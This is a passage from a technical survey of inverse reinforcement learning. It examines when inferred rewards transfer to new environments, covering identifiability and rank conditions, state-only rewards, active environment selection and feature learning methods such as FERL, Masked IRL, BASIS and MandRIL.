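Across nine tasks (a maze, block stacking and seven kinds of object manipulation), the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. It had the highest average on eight tasks and came a close second on the maze. Its lead over the best of nine other methods on each task averaged 24.7 percentage points. Some individual results are uncertain because each is based on five runs. On the door-locking task, for example, the method's success rate was 57.6%, with a margin of error of nearly 32 points, compared with 52.0% for the runner-up.

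The method helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, it averaged 85% on five tasks, while three standard methods averaged 70%. Liu and Zhang claim a clear advantage only with fewer demonstrations. In block stacking, success rose when the number of related tasks in the shared data went from two to four, but not from four to eight. In lever pulling, the number of tasks made almost no difference.

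The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The classifier and the distance estimate each helped on their own, but combining them worked best. Removing the demonstrations of other tasks made the results worse. Adding the distance bonus to an existing adversarial method improved its results on three of five tasks. All these scores come from agents trained alongside the reward, so they don't show whether a new agent could learn from the finished reward.

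One of the weaker methods in the comparison comes closer to testing that. It trains a similar multi-task classifier on demonstrations alone, freezes it, and then uses it to reward an agent. The agent succeeded only 14.6% of the time on average, which Liu and Zhang attribute to its exploiting errors in the frozen reward. Their own classifier keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so it can correct these errors as the agent finds them, but a new agent might find different errors.

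## When must an inferred reward still be right in a new environment?

A new agent can reveal errors in an inferred reward by visiting states that the original agent avoided, and a new environment can reveal more because it lets the agent do things that were impossible in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded.

### A better option appears

The earlier example with two features shows how this can happen even after an algorithm matches the expert perfectly. The expert mixes behaviours A and B equally. A has feature expectations (1, 0) and B has (0, 0.9), so only a reward in the direction (0.669, 0.743) makes the mixture optimal. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm planned with two other rewards and then stopped, because an equal mixture of A and B matched the expert. Suppose the agent then moves to an environment that still offers A and B but adds a behaviour D, with feature expectations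 (0.8, 0.3).

| Reward used for planning | A | B | D | Agent's choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, (0.669, 0.743) | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.758 | D | 0.758 |
| Algorithm's first, (0.743, 0.669) | 0.743 | 0.602 | 0.795 | D | 0.758 |
| Algorithm's second, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | B | 0.669 |

With the second reward, the agent chooses B and gives up 0.089, about 12% of the value it could have had.

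The guarantee behind matching still holds, but only for policies that match the expert's feature expectations. An equal mixture of A and B matches them and is worth 0.669 in the new environment, exactly what the expert earned in the old one. D has more of the first feature than the expert and less of the second, so whether it is better depends on the true reward weights, which the algorithm did not have to find before it stopped.

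The first reward is also wrong, but maximising it happens to lead to D. Any reward with positive weights also leads to D if its second weight is between two-thirds and four-thirds of the first. This result depends on the environment. If the added behaviour had feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5), its true value would be 0.706, but maximising the first reward would lead to A, which is worth 0.037 less.

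An inferred reward can meet either of two standards. The stricter one is *exact identification*, which means that the demonstrations rule out every reward except the true one and harmless variants of it, such as the true reward plus a constant in a process that never ends. Planning with the inferred reward is then optimal in any environment. The weaker standard requires only low *regret* in a stated set of environments. Regret is the value, measured by the true reward, that an agent loses by planning with the inferred one.

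### Rewards that depend only on the state

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Luo and Levine, aims for the stronger standard. In the walled grid, the shaped state-action table failed because its entry for "right in A" included the potential of B, where right used to lead. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot include the potential of the next state.

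Suppose the true reward r and the learned reward r′ both depend only on the state and produce the same behaviour in the training environment. They can then differ only by a shaping term:

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), for every action.

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, all the states the agent can reach from s in one move must have the same potential. The paper treats two states as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one move. If chains of these links connect every pair of states, the potential is the same everywhere, and r′ equals r plus a constant.

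A chessboard on which a piece must move to a neighbouring square at every step doesn't meet this condition, because no square leads to both a black and a white one. With γ = 0.9, adding −1 to the reward of every black square and 0.9 to that of every white square is shaping, so it doesn't change behaviour. But if a new environment lets the piece stand still, the altered reward gives it a reason to stop on white. In the six-cell grid, an agent that pushes against the edge stays where it is, which is enough to link all the cells.

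Yet two state-only rewards, one with a penalty for mud and one without, fitted every demonstration in that grid, because an expert that always takes a best action never enters the mud there. The proof avoids this ambiguity by assuming an *entropy-regularised* expert, which earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. Such an expert takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often. It would sometimes step into the mud, and an observer who knew its exact action probabilities in every cell could work out how much it dislikes mud.

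The proof also has a gap when transitions are random, because then only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action. For example, if there are two states and a coin toss picks the next one whatever the agent does, the states are linked, but every state-only reward produces the same behaviour, so the reward can't be inferred from demonstrations.

To learn a state-only reward, the algorithm splits the reward network of ordinary adversarial IRL into two networks, g and h:

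f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h captures the shaping, and the designer keeps only g for the new environment. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g ideally equals the true reward and h the expert's value function, each plus a constant. An unrestricted f(s, a) would instead converge to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which rewards the expert's old actions and is of little use when those actions lead to different states.

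The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round one side during training, and the researchers then moved the wall so that it had to go round the other. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They trained a new agent on each frozen reward in the changed environment. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

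| Source of the agent's behaviour | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Training on the learned state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Training on the learned state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the original environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the state-only reward, the ant also learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored only about 41% of what it did with the true reward, but every alternative left it unable to move forwards. Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. An older adversarial method that judges whole trajectories scored about −42 in the maze and −43 with the ant even with a state-only reward, and the researchers say that it had not learned the original tasks well.

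Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. In HalfCheetah, agents trained with state-only rewards scored 892, compared with 1,840 for agents trained with state-action rewards and 1,811 for the expert. One likely reason is that true rewards in such simulations often penalize effort, which depends on the action, so a state-only reward can express the penalty only indirectly.

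### Choosing tasks that reveal the reward

An observer who can choose the expert's next task can learn much more than one who watches a single task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an expert who brings the same unknown reward θ, such as a concern for safety, to every task. Each task adds a known reward R, and the expert acts optimally for θ + R. Both rewards depend only on the state. Two candidates for θ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, so the observer can set θ to 0 in one reference state and try to identify its values in the other states.

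The simplest method is a binary search. In every state except the reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state, where the reward is 0. The person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is above 0 and leaves if it is below.

Suppose the unknown reward for mud, θ, is −0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0, the person leaves, so θ is at most 0. Raising the task reward to 0.5 makes the mud worth 0.2, and the person stays, so θ is at least −0.5. At 0.25 the person leaves, which narrows the range to between −0.5 and −0.25. After ten tasks, the range is about 0.002 wide. The search covers all the states at once, because each demonstration shows what the person does from every starting state. The number of tasks therefore grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy, and not with the number of states.

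This shows that an expert who always takes a best action can reveal a reward exactly, without the randomness that the state-only proof needs. But near the end of the search, the expert must respond correctly to differences of a few thousandths. Also, few real environments offer the same two choices everywhere.

### Counting surprises instead

An agent usually can't choose its tasks, so it may be unable to identify the reward. If every task is the same, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration. It will learn nothing more about the reward, but it doesn't need to in order to perform well. Amin and colleagues therefore count *surprises*, which are tasks where the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only after a surprise.

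Each demonstration supplies an inequality much like those in maximum-margin IRL. If the agent chooses B in the A/B example and the person demonstrates D, the true weights must satisfy 0.8w₁ > 0.6w₂, which rules out the reward (0, 1). The algorithm encloses the rewards that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension for each unknown weight, and plans with the reward at its centre. After a surprise, it does the following:

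1. It cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and discards the half that the demonstration rules out.
2. It encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that fits around it.
3. It plans the next task with the new centre.

With d unknown weights, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a factor of exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). No surprise can remove the true reward or the small region around it, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of surprises is at most

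2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε).

With two features (d = 2), a tolerance of ε = 0.1, and feature expectations scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, this bound allows 48 surprises. With a hundred features, it allows about 121,000. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because in the worst case the number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε) for any algorithm.

The limit on the number of surprises holds however many tasks there are and however they vary, even though the method may never find the reward. But it does not limit how bad a surprise can be or how late the last one can come. A household robot could work for years without a surprise and then meet a task that depends on a weight it has never had to learn. The person also has to notice every serious mistake, and the robot has to be able to make such mistakes safely.

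In an intermediate case, the observer can choose the task rewards but has only one environment. The observer can then identify the reward weights only if the achievable policies' feature expectations vary in every direction. If every achievable policy collects the same amount of some feature, the observer cannot learn that feature's weight under any choice of task reward.

### What a second environment rules out

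An observer may also have experts who share one reward but work in different environments, such as the same delivery company's drivers in two cities. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this is enough. They assume entropy-regularised experts whose complete policies the observer knows. For one such expert, any function v that assigns a number to each state gives a reward that fits:

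r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the size of the bonus for randomness, T gives the transition probabilities, and the sum is over the next states s′. The last two terms shape the reward, so one expert's behavior leaves one number undetermined for each state.

A second expert gives another formula of this kind, with its own v and its own transitions, and both formulas must produce the same reward. This yields one linear equation for each state and action. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns, and one can never be determined because adding a constant to the reward changes nothing. The observer can identify everything else if and only if

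rank of [I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ], stacked over all actions a, = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations. Any reward shaping that cannot be detected in either environment must be a constant.

A single wall doesn't make two environments different enough to guarantee that an inferred reward will be right in a new one. In the six-cell grid, the potential of G is 0, so shaping leaves the other five potentials free. Adding a second expert in the walled grid only forces A and B to have equal potentials, because the two layouts differ only in the moves between those cells. Four potentials remain free, so a reward that fits both experts could still be wrong in a grid with a wall somewhere else.

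By contrast, Rolland and colleagues used a 100-cell grid in which some moves went to a random neighbouring cell. Lowering the frequency of these random moves from 40% to 20% was enough to identify the reward, because it changed the transitions everywhere. Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors also met the condition. An expert who cares more about the distant future makes different trade-offs, so comparing the two experts separates immediate rewards from later ones.

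The rank condition for two discount factors also closes the gap in the argument for state-only rewards. It requires the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices to have rank |S| − 1, and Rolland and colleagues note that the same requirement determines whether one expert can reveal a state-only reward. In the coin-toss example, all the differences are 0, so the condition correctly fails.

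#### Being unsure about the weather

Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus for every sunny day doesn't change what the agent should do, so no behaviour can show whether the expert's reward includes one. Economists call such a quantity an *exogenous variable*, and the proof covers any environment that has one.

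This uncertainty is harmless as long as the agent can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a less demanding test for a particular new environment, again by comparing ranks. The test determines whether observing an expert there would rule out any reward that the existing experts allow. If it wouldn't, every remaining reward leads to an optimal policy in the new environment; otherwise, at least one leads to a worse policy.

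The researchers tested this on a grid where a changing wind pushes the agent an extra step. The true reward was never identifiable, but the reward learned from four experts with different wind patterns produced the optimal policy under a new pattern. More experts added nothing. The researchers conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions. In an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest, two experts were enough to predict behaviour when the firm's fortunes varied far more than in the training data.

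Known features can make identification possible again. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. When the algorithm was given this form, data from two experts determined the three weights exactly, even though the same data could not determine an unrestricted reward. This is a strong argument for feature transfer, but it depends on having the right features. If the features left out something the firm cared about, the equations would have no exact solution or would give the wrong weights.

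### When the demonstrations run out

A rank condition either holds or fails, which causes problems when the observer has a finite number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with an example that has two states, 0 and 1, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

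Since actions barely affect the state, the experts' behaviour barely depends on the reward. The first expert is optimal under the exact opposite of the true reward, and the second is almost optimal. The rank condition holds for every β above 0, so an observer with unlimited data could rule out the opposite reward, but an observer with limited data couldn't if β were tiny. In a third environment where actions strongly affect the state, an agent that plans with the opposite reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where a step in state 1 earns 1.

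Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore define a reward as *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if its regret is at most ε in each of them. They still need regularised experts, but the observer only has to find a reward under which each expert is nearly optimal. The remaining question is how close to optimal each expert must be for the reward to transfer.

They replace the rank with *principal angles*, which measure how close two sets of directions are to overlapping. If the shaping terms hidden by two environments overlap only in the constant but are almost parallel in some other direction, a small error in the data can cause a large error in the reward, whereas wide angles keep the error small. They prove that two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough for approximate transfer to any transition probabilities, and that one expert is enough for transfer to small changes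 around its own environment. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in a number of steps that grows with K²/ε̂², where K is the number of experts and ε̂ is the shortfall the algorithm allows each expert.

Allowing some regret matters even when the environment changes only slightly, because exact transfer to every small variation, with each transition probability free to change, requires identifying the reward up to a constant. This wasn't necessary in the wind experiment because only the wind could change. A designer can therefore relax the problem by accepting some regret or by restricting which parts of the environment may differ, but must state which approach they are using.

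### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

If different environments reveal different parts of a reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a robotics laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration. After each batch of demonstrations, the learner chooses the next environment from a fixed list. The environments all have the same reward, unlike the tasks in repeated IRL.

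The reward is a weighted sum of known features. An environment provides information about a weight if changing that weight would noticeably change the expert's policy there. Villin and colleagues measure this with the curvature of the expert's regularised value, much as ELIRL used curvature to determine which errors in a reward mattered.

Their algorithm first visits every environment once to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what earlier demonstrations have provided. In the garden example, suppose the robot has 10 units of information about the weight for strawberries and 1 unit about the weight for nettles. One garden would add 2 units about strawberries, and another would add 0.5 units about nettles. The relative gains are 0.2 and 0.5, so the robot asks for a demonstration in the second garden.

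The same ratio limits the regret. After the first phase, the regret in any environment on the list is at most its information gain multiplied by a measure of the remaining statistical uncertainty. Asking where the gain is largest therefore targets the environment with the worst guarantee. The researchers prove that the largest regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments are on the list. The bound on the length of the first phase does grow with the list, but they describe it as conservative and found that a much shorter first phase worked well.

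In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well, and its rewards did best in environments outside the list. The alternatives included imitation learning, other IRL methods and an earlier algorithm that designs environments. For unseen environments, the guarantee has an extra error that more demonstrations can't remove, for example if no garden on the list has raspberries.

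### Solving for both environments together

Sometimes the demonstrations already exist and the new environment is known, for example when a company has recordings of drivers on a test track and data from city streets. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to use both datasets. The track data come from an entropy-regularised expert. The street data record the result of each move, but they contain no rewards, and the driver who produced them may have driven badly.

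An obvious approach is to infer the reward from the track first and then plan for the streets as if that reward were correct. The paper calls this *modular* transfer. Each stage solves an equation that relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

- On the track, q₁ = u + γ₁P₁q₁.
- On the streets, q₂ = r(q₁) + γ₂P₂Ω(q₂).

Here u comes from the expert's action probabilities, P₁ and P₂ average over the next state, and Ω replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version that fits an agent whose choices are partly random. The reward r(q₁) is the only connection between the two stages, so any error in q₁ passes directly into the reward for the streets, and the second stage cannot correct it.

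The *coupled* method solves both equations together. It looks for values with the smallest size, while an opponent searches for places where either equation fails and adds a penalty there. Because q₁ also appears in the street equation, penalties from the streets affect the solution for the track. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer. With limited data, the coupled method cancels the direct effect of small errors in the track equation, so an error of 0.1 contributes on the order of 0.01, its square, instead of 0.1.

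This removes only one source of error. Imprecise estimates of the transitions still cause errors in both methods, and the coupled method needs track data that cover the situations an optimal driver would meet on the streets. A test track without pedestrians leaves out the most important of these situations. The researchers report that experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with their theory.

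Coupling also doesn't resolve the ambiguity between rewards. The method chooses one by fixing the average reward over actions in every state, the same kind of rule that Tran and colleagues used against shaping. If the true reward doesn't satisfy this rule, the method can estimate its chosen reward perfectly and still plan badly on the streets.

### From probabilities back to margins

Most of these guarantees start from an expert that maximum-margin IRL doesn't assume.

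| Result | Assumed expert | What the method takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL with a state-only reward | Entropy-regularised | A true reward that depends only on the state |
| Amin and colleagues | Exactly optimal | Each environment, each task's own reward, and either states or features |
| Rolland and colleagues | Entropy-regularised, with a known policy | Transition probabilities; in one version, features |
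| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Regularised, seen through demonstrations | A class of possible rewards |
| Villin and colleagues | Entropy-regularised, with known randomness | Features |
| *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Entropy-regularised | An average reward for each state |

Some of the assumptions are flexible. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to other strongly convex penalties in place of entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, allow for imperfect experts, though this adds regret. But if an expert always takes the best action, the other actions have probability 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula for r(s, a) fails. The observer learns that one action is at least as good as another, but not by how much. Maximum-margin IRL mostly has inequalities like this, rather than the equations that the rank conditions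 count.

More environments still help, because each map in MMP adds inequalities that can exclude rewards the other maps allowed. However, the designer has no rank condition for checking whether there are enough maps. Repeated IRL studies the most similar setting, with inequalities that also come from an optimal expert, and shows that they can determine a reward if someone chooses the tasks well. With ordinary demonstrations, a designer can at least test a particular new environment by looking for two rewards that satisfy all the constraints but make different actions optimal there. For the walled grid, the rewards with and without a penalty for mud are such a pair.

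Learned features raise a separate problem, because results that rely on features assume the feature values are correct. Suppose an algorithm has found the exact weights in the A/B example, (0.669, 0.743), but learned its second feature from images that showed nothing like D. If the detector outputs 0.1 for D instead of 0.3, the agent values D at 0.609 and chooses A or B instead. More demonstrations of A and B would not reveal the mistake.

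## Do features from other sources transfer better?

If two properties always vary together in the demonstrations, as the police car and the motorcycle parked beside it did, more demonstrations like these can't correct the feature. Suppose a robot arm must carry coffee across a table where a laptop stands right in front of a seated person. The short route passes over the laptop and close to the person, while a detour avoids both but lowers the reward by 0.5. The demonstrator always takes the detour, but only to protect the laptop. One feature counts trips over the laptop and another counts trips close to the person, so the short route has feature totals of (1, 1) and the detour has (0, 0).

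Later, someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table. The arm now has to pass either the laptop or the person, and both routes are equally long.

| Weights (laptop, person) | Original table: short route | Original table: detour | New table: over the laptop | New table: past the person | Choice on the new table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), the true reward | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | Past the person |
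| (0, −1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | Over the laptop |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Either |

All of these rewards explain the detour equally well, no matter how often the demonstrator repeats it. A penalty on squared weights, like the one in MMP, favours (−0.5, −0.5), which leaves the robot indifferent on the new table.

Learning the features from camera images makes this worse. A single detector that responds to the laptop and the person together accounts for every demonstration, and new weights can't separate the two. The robot needs a separate detector for the laptop and evidence that the demonstrator cares about the laptop rather than the person. If it already has a detector for each, one demonstration with the laptop away from the person would determine the weights, and Villin and colleagues' method chooses such environments. Other researchers have looked for the features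 themselves outside the task's demonstrations.

### Teaching one feature at a time

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) have a person teach each feature before demonstrating the task, a method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the robot arm directly above it and guides the arm away until the distance seems safe. This records a *feature trace*, a sequence of states along which the feature's value only falls. A trace can run from the laptop towards the person, a movement no sensible demonstration of the coffee task would contain, so that closeness to the laptop falls while closeness to the person rises.

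Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later state. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, therefore gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons. A neural network φ assigns a value to every state, and the probability that s has a higher value than s′ is

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training minimises −log P over these pairs. If the network assigns a value of 2 to the earlier state and 0 to the later one, P is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it wrongly reverses these values, the loss is about 2.13.

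The feature's values also have to be consistent across traces. By default, every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. The algorithm therefore pairs the starting states of different traces, and likewise the end states, and adds a loss that is smallest when P is 0.5. Ten traces give 90 pairs. For more complicated features, the teacher can specify that a trace starts or ends at, say, 30% of the range. The comparisons determine the order of the values along a trace but not the size of the steps between them, which can distort a reward that adds several features together.

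Once the features are fixed, the reward is a weighted sum, and MaxEnt fits the weights using one to three demonstrations. In another version, the robot starts with some features and learns from a person who pushes the arm while it works. The robot compares the push with the most efficient push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably reacting to something the robot has no feature for, so the robot asks for traces.

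Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. They compared each learned feature with its true formula on 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. Height above the table and distance from a laptop needed only four traces, but a feature for passing between two objects needed more. Twelve volunteers, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. On average, their features were less accurate than an expert's, but their accuracy was much closer to the expert's than to that of untrained networks.

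The main comparison was with a deep MaxEnt network that learned the reward directly from positions and demonstrations. The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one across the arm's reachable states.

| What the robot had to learn | Features taught by an expert | Features taught by the volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature and its weight | FERL better | FERL better |
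| The whole reward, with one to three features | FERL better, though deep IRL caught up on the single simple feature | No significant difference |

In the volunteers' tests, deep IRL had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the physical robot, and the volunteers complained about the mouse, so the lack of a difference may understate what people could teach by moving a real arm. It could also mean that errors add up when a reward combines several badly taught features. The researchers told the volunteers which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can work out which features a robot is missing.

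Traces don't remove every accidental correlation either. The full state contained 27 position coordinates and 9 numbers for the gripper's rotation, and many of these change together whenever the arm moves. Bobu and colleagues had so much trouble training on positions and rotations together that they gave the network only one or the other. With a 97-number description of the arm and the objects, which is far smaller than a camera image, the network often fitted the wrong numbers.

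In the coffee example, traces help by separating the laptop from the person. A teacher who gives traces only for the laptop also shows that the laptop is the feature that matters. If she teaches both features, the detour is again consistent with every reward in the table.

#### Telling the robot what matters

Words can supply that missing information more cheaply. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". A large language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers in the state are relevant. The marks form a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one. Training then adds the penalty

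Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number. The reward network pays this penalty whenever its output depends on something irrelevant, such as the person's position. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but then a single mistake by the language model would hide information the robot needs.

If the instruction is just "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the demonstrator was avoiding. This would not help with the original coffee table, because the detour avoids both the laptop and the person. In such cases, the researchers tell the model to return every plausible interpretation of the instruction.

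In simulation and on a real arm, the method did up to 15% better than earlier IRL methods that take instructions, with up to 4.7 times less data, but the comparison does not include FERL. The method also needs each number in the state to have a name, such as "laptop position", so people or a vision system have already done part of the work of finding features. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) addresses another limitation of taught features, which is that their effect may depend on context. For example, a person may mind the arm passing over the laptop only when the cup is full.

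### Practising on known rewards

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) gets its features from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, BASIS, first trains on several tasks in one environment, with the true reward given after every move. It then learns from an expert's demonstrations of a new task in the same environment, without any rewards.

BASIS relies on *successor features*, ψ(s, a), which are the expected discounted feature totals when an agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. They are like feature expectations, but computed separately for each state and action. If the reward is w·φ, the value of taking action a in state s is w·ψ(s, a).

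In the six-cell grid, the totals from A are again (0.81, 0) for going right and (0.656, 0.81) for going down through the mud. For the potter who wants clay, w = (0, 1), so going right is worth 0 and going down is worth 0.81. The agent therefore switches to going down without replanning.

These totals assume that the agent leaves the mud and continues to the goal, but the potter's best policy is to stay in the mud, which is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. The successor features therefore have to change along with the weights when the new task has a different best policy.

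During pre-training, BASIS learns one feature network φ, one successor-feature network ψ and a separate weight vector for each task. It adjusts them to meet these conditions:

- w·φ predicts the reward the agent received.
- ψ(s, a) equals φ(s, a) plus γ times the successor features of the next state and action.
- w·ψ gives the action values of an agent that does well on the task while keeping its choices partly random.

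For the new task, BASIS keeps φ fixed and starts w at the average of the old weight vectors. It then adjusts w and ψ until the actions the expert tends to choose have higher values of w·ψ, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. The inferred reward is w·φ. This is feature transfer in the strict sense because only the reward's weights are new.

#### Fruit, a highway and a roundabout

In the first test, an agent saw images of a grid with red, orange and green fruit. It practised three tasks, each rewarding one colour. The expert in the new task picked 80% red and 20% orange fruit. The other tests used simulated driving on a highway and at a roundabout, with rewards for keeping to a target speed, a preferred lane and a set distance from the car in front. The new driver combined these preferences in a way not seen in pre-training.

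The baselines were an imitation method called IQ-Learn, an IRL method called inverse Q-learning, and a version of BASIS that pre-trained with IRL on demonstrations instead of known rewards. In every domain, BASIS earned more true reward than all three and needed less than a third as many demonstrations to beat their best results. On the highway, BASIS kept to the expert's preferred lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn. The version pre-trained with IRL used all the lanes about equally.

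In the fruit experiment, BASIS still fell 15 short of the expert's return of 40 after 10,000 demonstrations, although its reward predictions had reached their best level after about 100. The researchers scored the policy that BASIS learned together with the reward, not one retrained on that reward.

The comparison with IRL pre-training is directly relevant to where features should come from, but Abdulhai and colleagues built that baseline themselves. In the fruit grid, the baseline had not reached the maximum reward on the practice tasks when they stopped pre-training, so it may have needed longer. They also measured the squared error in the predicted reward, which favours BASIS because its known rewards fix the scale and rule out most shaping. By contrast, Bobu and colleagues rescaled all their learned rewards to the same range before comparing them.

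With successor features but no pre-training, BASIS still matched or beat all three baselines in the fruit grid and on the highway. This version did badly at the roundabout, where pre-training seems to have mattered most. Letting φ change during IRL made little difference on the highway, which suggests that the features learned from other rewards were already good enough there.

A designer who can write a reward for each colour of fruit has nearly written the features, since the new task only combines preferences for the same three colours. A fairer test would give the baselines those three reward functions as features. BASIS could still be useful if the simulator can compute the rewards but the robot has only a camera, because φ learns to recognise the fruit in images. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the expert's task.

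### Learning where to start

The method in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called MandRIL, also uses experience from other tasks, but it needs demonstrations of them instead of known rewards. To find good starting parameters θ for a reward network, it divides the demonstrations of each training task into two groups and does the following:

1. It takes a MaxEnt step on the first group, which gives the task's own parameters θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ).
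2. It measures how badly θ′ explains the second group, L₂(θ′).
3. It changes θ to reduce L₂(θ′), averaged over the tasks.

Here L₁ and L₂ are the MaxEnt losses on the two groups and α is the step size. Ordinary pre-training would reduce the loss at θ itself, which favours a compromise between all the tasks. In MandRIL, θ can be a poor reward for every task, as long as a few steps from it lead to a good one. Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to calculate how a change in θ would alter the result of step 1, including the effect on the MaxEnt policy.

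One set of experiments used SpriteWorld, a family of navigation tasks seen from above. Each task has one goal object and two obstacles, picked from a hundred objects, and the agent prefers some kinds of ground to others. The network took only pixels as input. It learned a reward from demonstrations in one layout, and the researchers tested that reward after rearranging the objects. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even for objects that had not appeared in training. A network trained from scratch needed about 20 to do as well. Ordinary pre-training on all the tasks did worse than training from scratch.

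The other experiments took place in simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to a place or carry an object from one place to another. There were 1,004 training tasks, and the network received five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives the success rates of the best policies under the learned rewards.

| Starting point | Familiar houses: carry | Familiar houses: walk | New houses: carry | New houses: walk |
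|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| From scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before any demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

Nearly all the benefit is in the carrying tasks, where MandRIL gained 8 to 10 percentage points over starting from scratch. The paper gives an overall success rate of 77.3% for MandRIL in familiar houses, but this doesn't fit its separate figures for walking and carrying tasks. The other rows imply that about half of those tasks were walking tasks, which would put MandRIL's overall rate near 72%.

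MandRIL's starting network is of little use before any demonstrations, and the method isn't strictly feature transfer, because the update changes the whole network. But ordinary pre-training on many tasks did not by itself produce a useful starting point, which is a reason for caution about reusing a reward network's inner layers.

### What the extra information costs

| Method | Extra information | Demonstrations of the new task | When the advantage disappeared |
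|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | About 10 traces per feature | 1 to 3 | With one simple feature, or when volunteers taught every feature |
| BASIS | A simulator, and true rewards for 3 fruit tasks or 10 highway tasks | 1 to 10,000 | It did not disappear in these tests |
| MandRIL | Demonstrations of many tasks, with known transitions | 5 in the houses | At about 20 demonstrations in SpriteWorld |

FERL learned a three-feature reward more accurately than deep IRL, and with less data. It used up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, or about 1,120 recorded states, while deep IRL used 30 demonstrations, or about 1,920 states. The next reward built from the same features would need only a few demonstrations. This makes FERL a good choice when an expert can recognise the missing features and show them by moving the robot, but an idea such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way.

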